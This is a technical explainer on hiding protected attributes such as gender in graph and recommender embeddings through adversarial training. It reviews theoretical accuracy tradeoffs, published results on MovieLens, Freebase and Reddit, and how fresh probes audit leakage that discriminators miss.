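The encoder can keep the information about cycling because cycling is unrelated to gender. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men were cyclists, a probe given only who cycles could predict gender correctly for 80% of people. The encoder would then have to blur the information about cycling too, and would lose more than the gender signal. *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (2026) names homophily as the main driver of biased link prediction. Homophily also makes the attribute useful for predicting links, so removing the attribute tends to reduce accuracy most in the graphs with the most bias.

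### What the theorems guarantee

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a minimum error for every predictor that satisfies demographic parity, however it works. They assume a yes-or-no target *Y* and an attribute with two values. Writing Err for the share of wrong answers within a group, the bound is

$$\text{Err}_{\text{women}} + \text{Err}_{\text{men}} \;\ge\; \big| P(Y=1 \mid \text{woman}) - P(Y=1 \mid \text{man}) \big| .$$

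The test data come from the 1994 US census, where 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned at least $50,000. A predictor that satisfies parity must predict earnings of at least $50,000 for the same share of men and women. If that share is 20%, the prediction is too low for at least 11.0% of the men and too high for at least 8.7% of the women. These error rates add up to at least 19.7%, the difference between the shares of men and women who earned that much. Any predicted share from 11.3% to 31.0% gives the same minimum, and a share outside that range gives a higher one. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of about 10% or more.

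The bound loosens when parity is only approximate. For a predictor that uses a debiased embedding, Zhao and Gordon subtract the best possible adversary's advantage from the bound. This advantage is the share of women the adversary labels as women minus the share of men it labels as women, so it is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect identification.

The bound sets a minimum for the total error, not for the extra error caused by hiding the protected attribute. In the census data, the two groups' errors already added up to 0.275 without any debiasing. That is above the minimum of 0.197, so the theorem alone doesn't show that parity must increase the error there.

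Liao, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Information Obfuscation of Graph Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for graph neural networks, which compute a node's embedding by combining information from its neighbours:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{women}} + \varepsilon_{\text{men}} \;\ge\; \delta - C\,W_1 \;\ge\; \delta - 2RC \cdot \text{Adv} .$$

Here ε is the cross-entropy loss within a group, δ is the difference between the groups' rates as before, and Adv is the best adversary's advantage. *W*₁ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the women's embeddings would have to move to coincide with the men's. *R* limits how far embeddings can lie from the origin, and *C* limits how quickly the predictor's output can change as an embedding moves.

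The version with *W*₁ helps when the two groups lie close together without overlapping. An adversary could then separate them perfectly, but a predictor with a small *C* must give both groups nearly the same predictions. The version with Adv is often much weaker than Zhao and Gordon's. With a difference of 0.2, an advantage of 0.05, *R* = 1 and *C* = 5, Zhao and Gordon's minimum is 0.15, while Liao and colleagues' is −0.3, which is uninformative.

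Both theorems concern a yes-or-no fact about one person, but they can cover links if we fix one end and ask, for example, whether each person is a friend of Ana. In the graph of 2,000 people without cycling, about 8% of women and 2% of men are Ana's friends, so under parity the error rates for women and men must add up to at least 0.06. Answering "no" for everyone satisfies parity, with error rates of 0.08 for women and 0.02 for men. A predictor given everyone's gender can't do better, because most women aren't Ana's friends either. Hiding gender therefore adds nothing to the classification error, although it lowers the AUC from 0.66 to 0.50. Neither theorem covers this loss of ranking accuracy, which is the measure most studies use for link prediction.

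*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) works out which combinations of accuracy and hiding are achievable, exactly for numerical targets and partially for classification. In its tests on real data, existing methods fell short of the best achievable combinations, so some of the accuracy lost in experiments is avoidable.

### Films, facts and Reddit comments

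Bose and Hamilton (2019) measured the loss on three graphs. They probed embeddings from ordinary training, from separate systems that each hide one attribute, and from a joint system that can hide any combination. The table shows the probes' scores, which are accuracies for age and occupation and AUCs for the rest.

| Attribute | No adversary | Separate system | Joint system | Without the embedding |
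|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens: gender | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.511 | 0.5 |
| MovieLens: age | 0.412 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.367 |
| MovieLens: occupation | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.121 | 0.126 |
| Freebase: label 0 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| Freebase: label 1 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| Freebase: label 2 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.5 |

On MovieLens, the task was to predict star ratings held back from training, with each number of stars treated as a separate relation between a user and a film. The joint system hid gender almost completely when tested, but the RMSE rose from 0.865 to 1.01. Bose and Hamilton describe the loss on MovieLens and Reddit as a roughly 10% relative increase in error, but these two figures give an increase of about 17%.

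The 17% rise in RMSE understates the loss. The ratings in MovieLens-1M have a standard deviation of about 1.12 stars, so a system that predicted the average rating every time would have an RMSE of about 1.12. The ordinary embedding improves on this by 0.25 stars. The debiased embedding, trained to hide age and occupation as well as gender, improves on it by only 0.11, so more than half of the improvement is lost.

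For Freebase, Bose and Hamilton used a sample of 14,940 entities and the TransD embedding method. The graph has no suitable personal attributes, so they used the three most common type labels, such as "award nominee", as stand-ins. Here the adversary removed much less information about the labels, and the joint system nearly doubled the mean rank of the correct answer, from 285 to 542. The separate systems had a mean rank of 320 and hid the labels almost as well. A mean rank of 542 still puts the correct answer in the top 4% on average, and a few correct answers ranked very low could account for much of the increase.

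Bose and Hamilton suggest that the labels were hard to remove because they are closely related to the facts being predicted. An embedding can hardly predict award nominations without distinguishing nominees from other entities. The result is weak evidence about removing gender or religion from knowledge-graph embeddings, but it illustrates the difficulty of removing an attribute that is nearly part of the prediction task.

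The Reddit graph has about 366,000 users and 18,000 communities, and it links each user to the communities they commented in during November 2017. Reddit doesn't publish users' gender or age, so Bose and Hamilton picked ten popular communities at random and tried to hide whether each user had commented there. They trained on 90% of the roughly seven million links and tested on the rest. They report that the attributes became nearly impossible to predict and that link-prediction performance fell by about 10%, but they published the scores only as bar charts. The joint system did slightly worse than the separate ones at both hiding attributes and predicting links. Users' other comments could still support most of the predictions, perhaps because ten communities are a tiny part of the graph.

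### The last part of hiding costs most

Bose and Hamilton also varied the removal weight on MovieLens. As expected, larger weights hid gender better and increased the RMSE, but again they only plotted the results. Zhao and Gordon give numbers for a network that predicts income from the census records while an adversary tries to guess gender. The parity gap in this table is the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income.

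| Removal weight | Error rate | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.028 |

Raising the weight to 5 removed more than four fifths of the gap and added about one percentage point of error. Raising it from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points and barely changed the gap. These results come from census records, which aren't a graph, but Liao and colleagues found a similar pattern on MovieLens-1M using a graph neural network called ChebNet. With moderate removal, the gender AUC fell from 0.707 to 0.605, about halfway to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the RMSE rose by 2%, from 0.852 to 0.872. With stronger removal, the AUC fell to about 0.53, but the RMSE rose to about 1.26 or more, which is worse than predicting the average rating every time.

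GraphSAGE, another graph neural network, behaved differently. Moderate removal increased its RMSE from 0.849 to 0.893 but reduced the gender AUC only from 0.734 to 0.715. Stronger removal lowered the AUC to 0.516 and raised the RMSE to 0.970, a 14% increase that is close to Bose and Hamilton's result. When Liao and colleagues ran Bose and Hamilton's method, it hid gender much less well, with an AUC of 0.678 and an RMSE of 0.874. When GraphSAGE was trained to hide occupation, its RMSE was 1.117, the same as a constant prediction, apparently because it had reached the trivial solution of using the same embedding for every node.

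Liao and colleagues tested ChebNet with weights from 0 to 1,000 and found that training became less stable when the weight was above 10. Their weights scale the adversary's learning rate, so they aren't comparable with Bose and Hamilton's.

A network can also lose its accuracy without hiding the attribute. On CiteSeer, a graph of 3,327 scientific papers and their citations, Liao and colleagues tried to hide each paper's subject while predicting who cites whom. They scored the probe with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect answers. As the weight rose from 0.75 to 1.5, one network's AUC for citations fell from 0.867 to 0.500, no better than guessing, yet the probe's score fell only from 0.785 to 0.652. Papers mostly cite others on the same subject, so CiteSeer is close to the graph in which gender alone drives friendship. But in theory, an embedding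 that loses all its accuracy can at least hide the attribute, so the training itself must have failed here.

### Occupation in DBpedia after filtering

Arduini and colleagues didn't test link prediction after filtering, so they can't show how much accuracy is lost. Instead, they tested whether a new classifier could still predict a person's occupation from the filtered embedding. The ranges in the table cover two embeddings trained with each method and both settings of the reconstruction weight.

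| Embedding | Gender accuracy before | Gender accuracy after | Occupation accuracy before | Occupation accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransH | 0.67 | 0.44–0.54 | 0.49 | 0.48–0.49 |
| TransD | 0.68 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.49 | 0.41–0.44 |

Accuracy at predicting gender fell to around the chance level of 0.5, both for people with few links and for people with many. The TransD embeddings lost between 10% and 16% of their accuracy at predicting occupation, so Arduini and colleagues' conclusion that filtering doesn't hurt this task is true only of TransH. Such a loss is unsurprising, since many occupations are much more common in one gender.

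Predicting occupation this way is also easier than predicting links, because the new classifier can adapt to any consistent change that the filter makes, while the original link score can't. The filtered embeddings could therefore predict occupation well and still predict birthplaces less accurately than the unfiltered ones.

### Adversarial recommenders in 2025

More recent tests on recommenders report widely different losses in accuracy. *FedAU2* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies federated recommenders, in which each user's data stays on the user's own device. Its method applies the adversarial penalty only to users whose attribute the discriminator currently predicts correctly, so that confident but wrong predictions can't push the embedding in a useless direction. NDCG@10, which is higher when films the user actually chose appear near the top of a list of ten recommendations, fell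 by 4.5% on average.

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) found in *LEGO* that an older adversarial method reduced NDCG@10 by 30.3% on average. The table shows results from both studies for hiding gender on MovieLens-1M. The recommenders FedNCF, FedVAE and FedRAP are from Li and colleagues' study, and the other three are from Yu and colleagues' study. A probe that only guesses has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

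| Recommender | Change in NDCG@10 | Probe's balanced accuracy before | Probe's balanced accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedNCF | −10% | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| FedVAE | −4% | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| FedRAP | +2% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| NCF | +4% | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| LightGCN | −52% | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| MultVAE | −46% | 0.72 | 0.64 |

FedRAP's recommendations improved slightly, but its embedding still revealed a good deal about gender, so incomplete hiding partly explains why it lost no accuracy. LightGCN and MultVAE lost about half of their accuracy and still revealed as much about gender as FedRAP did. Only NCF hid most of the gender information without losing accuracy. Both accuracy and hiding evidently depend heavily on the recommender's design and the details of training.

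The two studies share several authors, but adversarial training is the proposed method in one and a competing method in the other. Researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method, and Yu and colleagues had to adapt the adversarial method to NCF and LightGCN themselves. But accuracy also fell by almost half on MultVAE, the model the adversarial method was designed for, so poor adaptation can't be the whole explanation.

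The loss also varies among methods without an adversary. Yu and colleagues' own method lost 3.4% on average. On a network of political blogs, *k-hop Fairness* (2026) reports a link-prediction AUC of 0.76 for an ordinary embedding based on random walks and 0.67 for a version adjusted for fairness.

Longer training may account for part of the accuracy loss. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (2022) compared an ordinary MultVAE with an adversarial one throughout training. Both gave their best recommendations early and then got slightly worse because of overfitting. The probe's accuracy on the adversarial version fell substantially only later, so hiding gender requires training past the point where recommendations start to get worse. Part of the drop in NDCG therefore comes from overfitting rather than from removing information about gender, and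 better protection against overfitting might recover it.

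## Is the attribute really gone?

Losing accuracy is worthwhile only if the embedding no longer reveals the attribute. During training, the only evidence of this is the discriminator's score. A score no better than chance is weak evidence, because the discriminator's loss measures the leakage only if no other discriminator could do better, which is rarely true in practice. An audit therefore has to rely on fresh probes, which are new classifiers trained to predict the attribute from the finished embedding.

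### Why a discriminator can miss the attribute

A discriminator may be too simple to detect an attribute that is still in the embeddings. Suppose women's embeddings are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men's are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers of people at each point. Logistic regression, which multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results, does best with weights of zero, so it gives everyone a probability of 0.5. A small neural network can learn to multiply the two entries, whose product is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

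Knobbout got a similar result when trying to hide which pictures of handwritten digits showed an 8. Always answering "no" is right about 90% of the time, because about 90% of the digits aren't 8s. After Knobbout's modified game with a single encoder, a fresh logistic regression scored 0.91, so anyone who checked only with that would have thought the 8s were well hidden. But a fresh neural network scored 0.98, compared with 0.99 without any hiding. With three stacked encoders, the neural network's score fell to 0.93.

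A discriminator can also fall to chance because it lags behind the encoder, even though a newly trained copy would do well. A larger discriminator doesn't necessarily help, because it takes longer to adapt. When Knobbout used the plain adversarial game on film reviews, a newly trained neural probe scored 0.65 if the discriminator had been a logistic regression and 0.69 if it had been a neural network. Knobbout argues that the simpler discriminator converges faster and so gives the encoder a more useful signal, but the difference is small compared with the spread of about 0.12 between runs.

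### How to audit an embedding

A sound audit has five steps:

1. Freeze the embedding and decide what an outsider would see. Feng and colleagues give their attacker only the user embeddings, but they note that attackers can also exploit recommendation lists. If outsiders will also receive the films' embeddings, the probe should have them too.
2. Set aside some people for the final test, and keep their attributes from the discriminator as well as from the probe. Otherwise the test covers only people whose attributes the encoder has practised hiding.
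3. Train several kinds of probe, including a logistic regression and at least one network larger than the discriminator.
4. Compare each probe with the majority baseline, or with the same probe trained on randomly shuffled attribute labels. If the groups differ in size, use AUC or balanced accuracy.
5. Repeat everything with different random seeds, retraining the embedding each time as well as the probe.

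The last step matters because the results of adversarial training vary widely between runs. In Knobbout's plain game with the neural discriminator, a single run could easily have given 0.57 or 0.81 instead of the average of 0.69. Knobbout followed a procedure close to this one, using separate data for evaluation, two kinds of fresh probe and ten repetitions.

### What fresh probes found in tweets

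Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, made the best-known comparison between a discriminator and a fresh probe. They trained encoders on about 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while training a discriminator to predict the race, gender or age group of the tweet's author. The race labels were inferred from the author's location and wording, so they were unusually easy to predict from the text. Each attribute had two equally common values, so the majority baseline was 50%.

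When the encoder was trained to predict sentiment while hiding race, the discriminator's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network with the same design on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training it reached 59.7%. The table shows the new network's accuracy in all four settings.

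| Main task | Hidden attribute | Without an adversary | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For gender and age, the fresh probe kept more than three quarters of its original advantage over guessing, even though the discriminator's final score, within about half a point of 50%, suggested complete success. For race, the probe kept between two fifths and three fifths. The discriminator's score therefore didn't even show which attributes the encoder had hidden best.

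Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the discriminator by making it up to 27 times wider, raising the removal weight and using several discriminators at once. Five discriminators worked best for race and gender, and a removal weight of 5 worked best for age, but the fresh probe still reached 53% to 55% accuracy. With ten discriminators, the encoder could no longer learn its main task. They also found that fresh probes could recover the attributes from the training tweets, so the leakage was not just a failure to generalise to new tweets.

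A repeat of the experiment used data in which race correlated with sentiment, which is closer to a graph with homophily, where the attribute helps with the main task. The fresh probe predicted race with 73.5% accuracy without an adversary and 60.6% with the standard one. Wider discriminators raised the probe's accuracy to between 64% and 69%, while using five discriminators together lowered it to 58.6%.

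### Faces, reviews and health records

An ordinary fresh probe can also underestimate how much information about the attribute remains. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) first probed adversarially trained representations directly, using a network of the same design as the discriminator. They then transformed the representations and probed them again. The table gives the probes' accuracy on four of the paper's data sets.

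| Data | Hidden attribute | Majority baseline | No adversary | After adversarial training | After transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Age in nine bands | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 32.6% |
| Faces | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% |
| Photographs of places | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 19.7% |
| Yelp reviews | Author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | 31.4% |

On the face data, the direct probe suggested that adversarial training had removed nearly half of the usable information about race, but after the transformation the estimate fell to about a seventh. Adversarial training had hardly changed the health records. Xie and colleagues had earlier reported much less leakage. Song and Shmatikov attribute the difference to the earlier study's use of logistic regression as the probe, which is a weaker model than the discriminator used in training.

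A larger removal weight didn't reliably help. On the faces and the Yelp reviews, it made the hidden attribute easier to recover. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the discriminator's signal may have overwhelmed the rest of the training.

They also found that a network's representations can encode an attribute that never varied in its training data. They trained networks to recognise gender using faces of a single race, then showed them faces of four races. Probes recovered race from the resulting representations with 61% to 62% accuracy, about the same as after training on all four. Adversarial training can only hide attributes that someone has listed and labelled, and it couldn't have hidden race here because a discriminator can't learn to guess race from faces of a single race.

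### A recent case, and what carries over to graphs

The same discrepancy appears in current work. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, predicted the age of mice from gene activity while hiding each animal's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the source data set. They updated the discriminator five times for every two encoder updates aimed at hiding these attributes. The discriminator's loss rose and then levelled off, which they took as a sign of successful hiding. But a plain logistic regression trained on the frozen representations recovered considerably more information about the attributes than a probe trained on shuffled labels. Larger removal weights usually reduced the leak.

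Paul and colleagues suggest that the cause could be a discriminator with too little capacity or a statistical connection between the attributes and age. Too little capacity seems unlikely, because the discriminator was much larger than the logistic regression that succeeded. The choice of final network may also have contributed, because they kept the version that predicted age best, which could favour points in training when the encoder was hiding less.

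None of these three studies used a graph. The size of a leak depends on the data, so a figure for tweets is a poor guide to film ratings. But the discriminator has the same timing problem in any adversarial game, and the 2025 recommender results show that leaks also occur with graphs. After adversarial training, probes still recovered gender from some recommenders with a balanced accuracy of 0.63 or 0.64.

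Testing on unseen people may matter even more for graphs than for text. A text encoder applies the same function to every tweet, so it has to learn a general way of hiding race. Many graph embeddings instead give each person a list of numbers that training can adjust separately. The encoder could therefore hide the attributes of the people the discriminator is trained on without learning anything that protects other people.

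### Neighbours can reveal what a person's own embedding hides

In a graph, unlike a set of separate tweets, a person's neighbours can also reveal the attribute. Even if we set Ana's number to zero in the six-person graph to hide her gender, her friends Bea and Cleo are at 1.00 and 0.73. Their average is 0.87, which is clearly on the women's side. In a film recommender, a user's neighbours are films. Bose and Hamilton's discriminator skips them, so nothing directly stops a film's embedding from encoding that mostly women like it.

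Wu, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation*, measured this on MovieLens-1M. They used two ordinary embedding methods, PMF, which learns a list of numbers for each user and film, and GCN, a graph neural network. For each user, they averaged the embeddings one, two or three links away and trained a probe on the average. The table shows the probe's AUC for gender.

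| What the probe sees | PMF | GCN |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own embedding | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Films the user rated | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Users who rated those films | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Films those users rated | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The films' embeddings revealed gender almost as well as the user's own embedding, and embeddings farther from the user in the graph revealed less. GCN leaked more than PMF at every distance, which fits Liao and colleagues' argument that combining information from neighbours increases leakage. For age, the average of the films' embeddings scored 0.378 with GCN, only just above the majority baseline of 0.367.

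Wu and colleagues' remedy, FairGo, starts from a finished embedding and filters the films as well as the users. Its discriminator tries to guess the attribute from each user's filtered embedding and also from a summary of the user's neighbourhood. The simplest summary is an average of the filtered films, weighted by the user's ratings:

$$\mathbf{p}_u = \frac{\sum_v r_{uv}\,\mathbf{f}_v}{\sum_v r_{uv}},$$

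where *r* is the rating that user *u* gave film *v*, and **f** is the film's filtered embedding. If a user gave five stars to a film at 1 and one star to a film at −0.5, the summary is (5 − 0.5)/6 = 0.75. The filters have to keep the ratings predictable while making both the user's embedding and this summary useless to the discriminator.

The next table compares FairGo with Wu and colleagues' run of Bose and Hamilton's method on MovieLens and a Last.fm dataset of music listening. The AUC is for predicting gender.

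| Embedding | MovieLens RMSE | MovieLens AUC | Last.fm RMSE | Last.fm AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 0.856 | 0.704 | 0.703 | 0.570 |
| Bose and Hamilton's method | 0.920 | 0.518 | 0.726 | 0.541 |
| FairGo, starting from GCN | 0.907 | 0.504 | 0.707 | 0.535 |

FairGo scored better on every measure, but the difference in hiding gender on MovieLens is too small to mean much. Wu and colleagues tested the probe on a fifth of the users, about 1,200 people. With a sample that small, guessing would produce an AUC between about 0.46 and 0.54 in 95% of tests. The Last.fm test covered some 72,000 people, which narrows that range to roughly 0.495 to 0.505. Both methods therefore left gender detectable on Last.fm, and FairGo removed only about half of the advantage over guessing that the ordinary embedding gave the probe.

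The starting embedding also explains part of FairGo's better accuracy. With PMF instead of GCN, its RMSE on MovieLens was 0.915, much closer to Bose and Hamilton's 0.920. For age on MovieLens, the probe scored 0.314 after FairGo and 0.342 after Bose and Hamilton's method. Both scores are below the majority baseline of always guessing the most common age band, which means the probe is poor. The gap between them therefore isn't evidence that FairGo hides age better, though Wu and colleagues count the lower score as better hiding.

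FairGo's own audit has three weaknesses. The probe was linear, like the one that missed the handwritten 8s. Wu and colleagues split the ratings, rather than the users, into training and test sets, so they apparently trained the filters on the test users' attributes. They also report no separate probe of the films' embeddings after filtering. Their measurements of neighbours come from ordinary embeddings, which shows that the leak exists before debiasing but not how much of it remains after Bose and Hamilton's method or after FairGo.

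### Inferring attributes from a defended graph

A graph can reveal people's attributes even if no one releases an embedding. Song and Palanisamy studied an outsider who tries to infer several attributes of each person at once, using what is known about people in another graph. In tests on four graphs, including two from a social network, the outsider could still partly recover the attributes after the graph's owner had applied a defence.

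One defence used differential privacy, which adds noise so that the published graph depends very little on any one person. It helped on the smallest graph but much less on the larger ones, even at strict settings. The other defence, designed to weaken associations with protected attributes, generally left more of those attributes recoverable than the noise did. The people most at risk had many links and neighbours who resembled them. Song and Palanisamy also warn that an outsider who rarely gets all of a person's attributes right may still get most of them right.

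Neither defence was an adversarially trained embedding, so these results don't measure how well adversarial training hides the attribute. They still matter for anyone who plans to release a debiased embedding together with the graph, because debiasing the embedding doesn't change the links, and an outsider can try to infer the attribute from those instead.

### What a failed probe establishes

If a probe can predict the attribute for unseen people, this shows that the embedding leaks it. A failed probe is harder to interpret because a probe's loss, like the discriminator's, gives only a lower bound on the leakage. For a balanced attribute with two values, guessing gives a loss of 0.693. A probe with a loss of 0.65 therefore shows that the leakage is at least 0.043, while a probe that does no better than guessing shows only that the leakage is at least zero, which is true of every embedding.

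If a logistic regression fails to predict gender and its best weights are zero, women and men have the same average embedding, because the slope of its loss at zero is proportional to the difference between the two averages. Every film's dot-product score is then the same on average for women and men, but individual recommendations can still differ. In the earlier example with four points, a film at (1, 1) scores 2 for half of the women, −2 for the other half and 0 for all the men. A service that recommends films scoring above 1 would recommend this one to half of the women and none of the men.

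If several strong probes fail on a large group of unseen people, others with similar tools and data are unlikely to do much better on average. But the average may hide a serious leak for a few people. Suppose an embedding of 6,040 users, half women and half men, reveals the gender of 4% of them (242 people) with certainty and nothing about the rest. The best probe would be right for 52% of people. In a test on 1,208 users, chance alone can shift the accuracy by nearly three points either way, so the result would look like guessing. The probe's most confident predictions would show the leak, because it would be right about all of the roughly 48 exposed people in the test.

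Elazar and Goldberg found a milder version of this pattern in tweets. They trained ten encoders with different random seeds, each with its own fresh probe, to see which tweets consistently revealed the author's race. At least nine of the ten probes agreed on 946 of about 10,000 tweets, and their shared prediction was correct for 82% of these, compared with 56% of all tweets for a single probe. The owner of an embedding can retrain it ten times before releasing it to find out whose attributes are still exposed. An outsider usually couldn't do this, because they would have only one version.

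## What happens when several attributes must be hidden at once?

A user might ask a film service to ignore their gender, their age, both or neither. *K* attributes allow 2^*K* different requests, because each attribute can be either hidden or not. Three attributes give 8 requests, ten give 1,024, and fifty give about 10^15. Training a separate embedding for every request is practical only when *K* is very small. At one hour each, 1,024 embeddings would take six weeks to train, and the service would have to retrain them all to learn from new ratings.

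The service could instead hide every attribute for everyone, which takes only one embedding. But people who never asked for this would also get worse recommendations, and the list of attributes could become very long. Bose and Hamilton point out that a user may want the service to ignore a particular friendship, or the fact that they once looked at a particular item. Any link in the graph could then be a protected attribute, and an embedding that hid them all would have nothing left to predict from. Their Reddit test, which hid whether people had commented in ten chosen communities, is a small version of this problem.

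### One filter for each attribute

Bose and Hamilton train one filter for each attribute and average the outputs of the filters that a request calls for. If **h** is a person's unfiltered embedding, *f*ₖ is the filter for attribute *k*, and *S* is the set of attributes to hide, the person's embedding becomes

$$\mathbf{z}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{k \in S} f_k(\mathbf{h}).$$

Ten attributes then need ten filters instead of 1,024 embeddings. For each training batch, the system randomly selects which attributes to hide, including each with probability one half. It averages the outputs of the corresponding filters, and a separate discriminator for each selected attribute tries to predict that attribute from the average. The encoder's penalty is the sum of these discriminators' terms. Training the filters in many different combinations should help them work in new ones.

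When a fair coin flip decides whether to include each attribute, requests tend to be long. With ten attributes, about two thirds of requests list four to six of them, and only 1% list exactly one. With fifty, a request for a single attribute would practically never come up, although real users might well want to hide only one or two. Bose and Hamilton mention that other ways of drawing the requests may suit particular applications.

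The joint system hid gender slightly better on MovieLens than a system trained to hide gender alone, but did slightly worse than the separate systems on Reddit. Bose and Hamilton attribute the MovieLens result to correlations among gender, age and occupation, which mean that removing one attribute helps to remove the others. The results from their separate systems are consistent with this. Training to hide only age lowered the AUC for gender from 0.712 to 0.541, and training to hide only occupation lowered it to 0.551. Another possible explanation is that the penalty was strong enough to destroy information of every kind. In any case, the joint system's advantage of about 0.02 in AUC is too small to rely on, because the probe was tested on only about 600 users, and with so few, chance alone can move an AUC by about 0.05 in either direction.

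### Requests that never came up in training

To test new combinations, Bose and Hamilton held back a tenth of the possible requests on Reddit. The probes' average AUC was only 0.025 worse on these than on requests the system had practised. (This figure measures how well the system hid the attributes. It says nothing about link prediction.)

The test was fairly easy, though. Each held-back request differs from ten others by a single attribute, and if the held-back requests were chosen at random, about nine of those ten were available in training. A request for five attributes averages five filters, so its result is unlikely to differ much from the result for a similar request with four or six.

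Bose and Hamilton then raised the number of attributes. The probes' average AUC on held-back requests was 0.569 with both 20 and 30 attributes, 0.556 with 40, and 0.519 with 50. Attributes probably did not become easier to hide as their number grew. The longer lists add less popular communities, which may be harder to predict from any embedding, but there are no scores for an ordinary embedding to test this. The encoder may also have discarded more information of every kind. Link-prediction scores could rule this out, but Bose and Hamilton give none for these runs. They state only that they found no statistically significant decline in hiding or accuracy.

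An average over 50 attributes can also conceal failures. If the system hid 45 communities perfectly and the probes scored 0.69 on the other five, the average would be only 0.519.

### How averaging can bring an attribute back

Suppose an embedding has two entries, one for gender and one for religion, and each is either 1 or −1. Ana's embedding is (1, −1). The gender filter sets the first entry to 0, giving (0, −1), and the religion filter sets the second to 0, giving (1, 0). Each filter completely removes its own attribute, but the average of their outputs is (0.5, −0.5). The signs still reveal both Ana's gender and her religion, because each filter keeps the entry that the other removes.

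More filters make this worse. With four attributes, one filter sets the gender entry to 0 and the other three leave it at 1, so the average is 0.75. Applying the filters one after another would solve the problem in this example, since the religion filter would turn (0, −1) into (0, 0). In a real system, however, each filter after the first would have to handle inputs that earlier filters had already changed.

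Bose and Hamilton's training should discourage this leak, because the discriminators are applied to the average. At (0.5, −0.5), both discriminators would succeed and the encoder would be penalized. But the encoder can avoid the penalty for every request only if each filter removes all the attributes. Suppose the gender entry is 0 when a user hides only gender. It must still be 0 when the user hides religion as well, so the religion filter's output must also have a gender entry of 0. The same argument applies to every pair of attributes. A request to hide only religion then removes the information about gender too, which defeats the purpose of letting users choose what to hide.

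This argument holds exactly only for filters that scale each entry separately. More complicated filters might find other solutions, but they have the same tradeoff between leaking attributes and removing too much.

### The 2020 rerun on Freebase

In *Debiasing knowledge graph embeddings*, Fisher, Mittal and colleagues (2020) tested Bose and Hamilton's published code by trying to hide people's gender, religion, ethnicity and nationality in TransE embeddings of a Freebase sample of about 15,000 entities. The table shows how accurately a newly trained probe recovered each attribute.

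| Embedding | Gender | Religion | Ethnicity | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 0.767 | 0.292 | 0.142 | 0.594 |
| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0.552 | 0.534 | 0.799 |
| Trained without the four attributes' facts | 0.853 | 0.402 | 0.420 | 0.690 |
| One filter, for the attribute in question | 0.933 | 0.406 | 0.391 | 0.732 |
| All four filters, averaged | 0.934 | 0.423 | 0.472 | 0.736 |

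With all four filters applied, the probe still recovered gender 93.4% of the time. Deleting the facts about the four attributes before training hid each attribute better than the filters did, but the comparison is probably unfair because the filters apparently had to work on a graph that still contained those facts.

Link prediction also got much worse. The mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.680 to 0.426, and the share of tests with the correct answer in the top ten fell from 87% to 66%. Each pass through the data took 533 seconds instead of 68, so 50 passes would take more than seven hours instead of just under one. These timings come from a desktop CPU, and the gap might be smaller on hardware designed for neural networks. Fisher and colleagues' own method, which has no filters, took at most 89 seconds per pass.

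Fisher and colleagues blame the leaks on averaging. Their results support this for ethnicity, which the probe recovered with 39.1% accuracy after one filter and 47.2% after four. But the extra filters barely changed the probe's accuracy on the other three attributes. The gender filter had already failed on its own, so averaging can't be the main reason gender leaked.

They also measured leakage through the embedding's own scores, by subtracting the average score of the false values from the score of a person's true value. For gender, this gap was 2.79 in the ordinary embedding, 2.75 with one filter and 6.85 with four. They take the large gap as a sign that the averaged filters leak. However, dot-product scores also grow when an embedding's numbers get larger, so the gap can increase even if gender is no easier to guess. The probe's nearly unchanged accuracy suggests this happened here.

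The rerun may not have been a fair test. Fisher and colleagues tuned their own method's removal weight separately for gender and for the other attributes, but used a weight of 10 for the filters, hoping to match their own method's accuracy. Bose and Hamilton's paper gives 1,000 as the default. A weight of 10 isn't unreasonable in itself, since the code for that paper, *Flexible Fairness Constraints*, uses 10 in its example command for MovieLens and 1,000 in the one for Reddit. A higher weight might have hidden more in the rerun, but it would be unlikely to have restored the reciprocal rank, which had already fallen by 37%.

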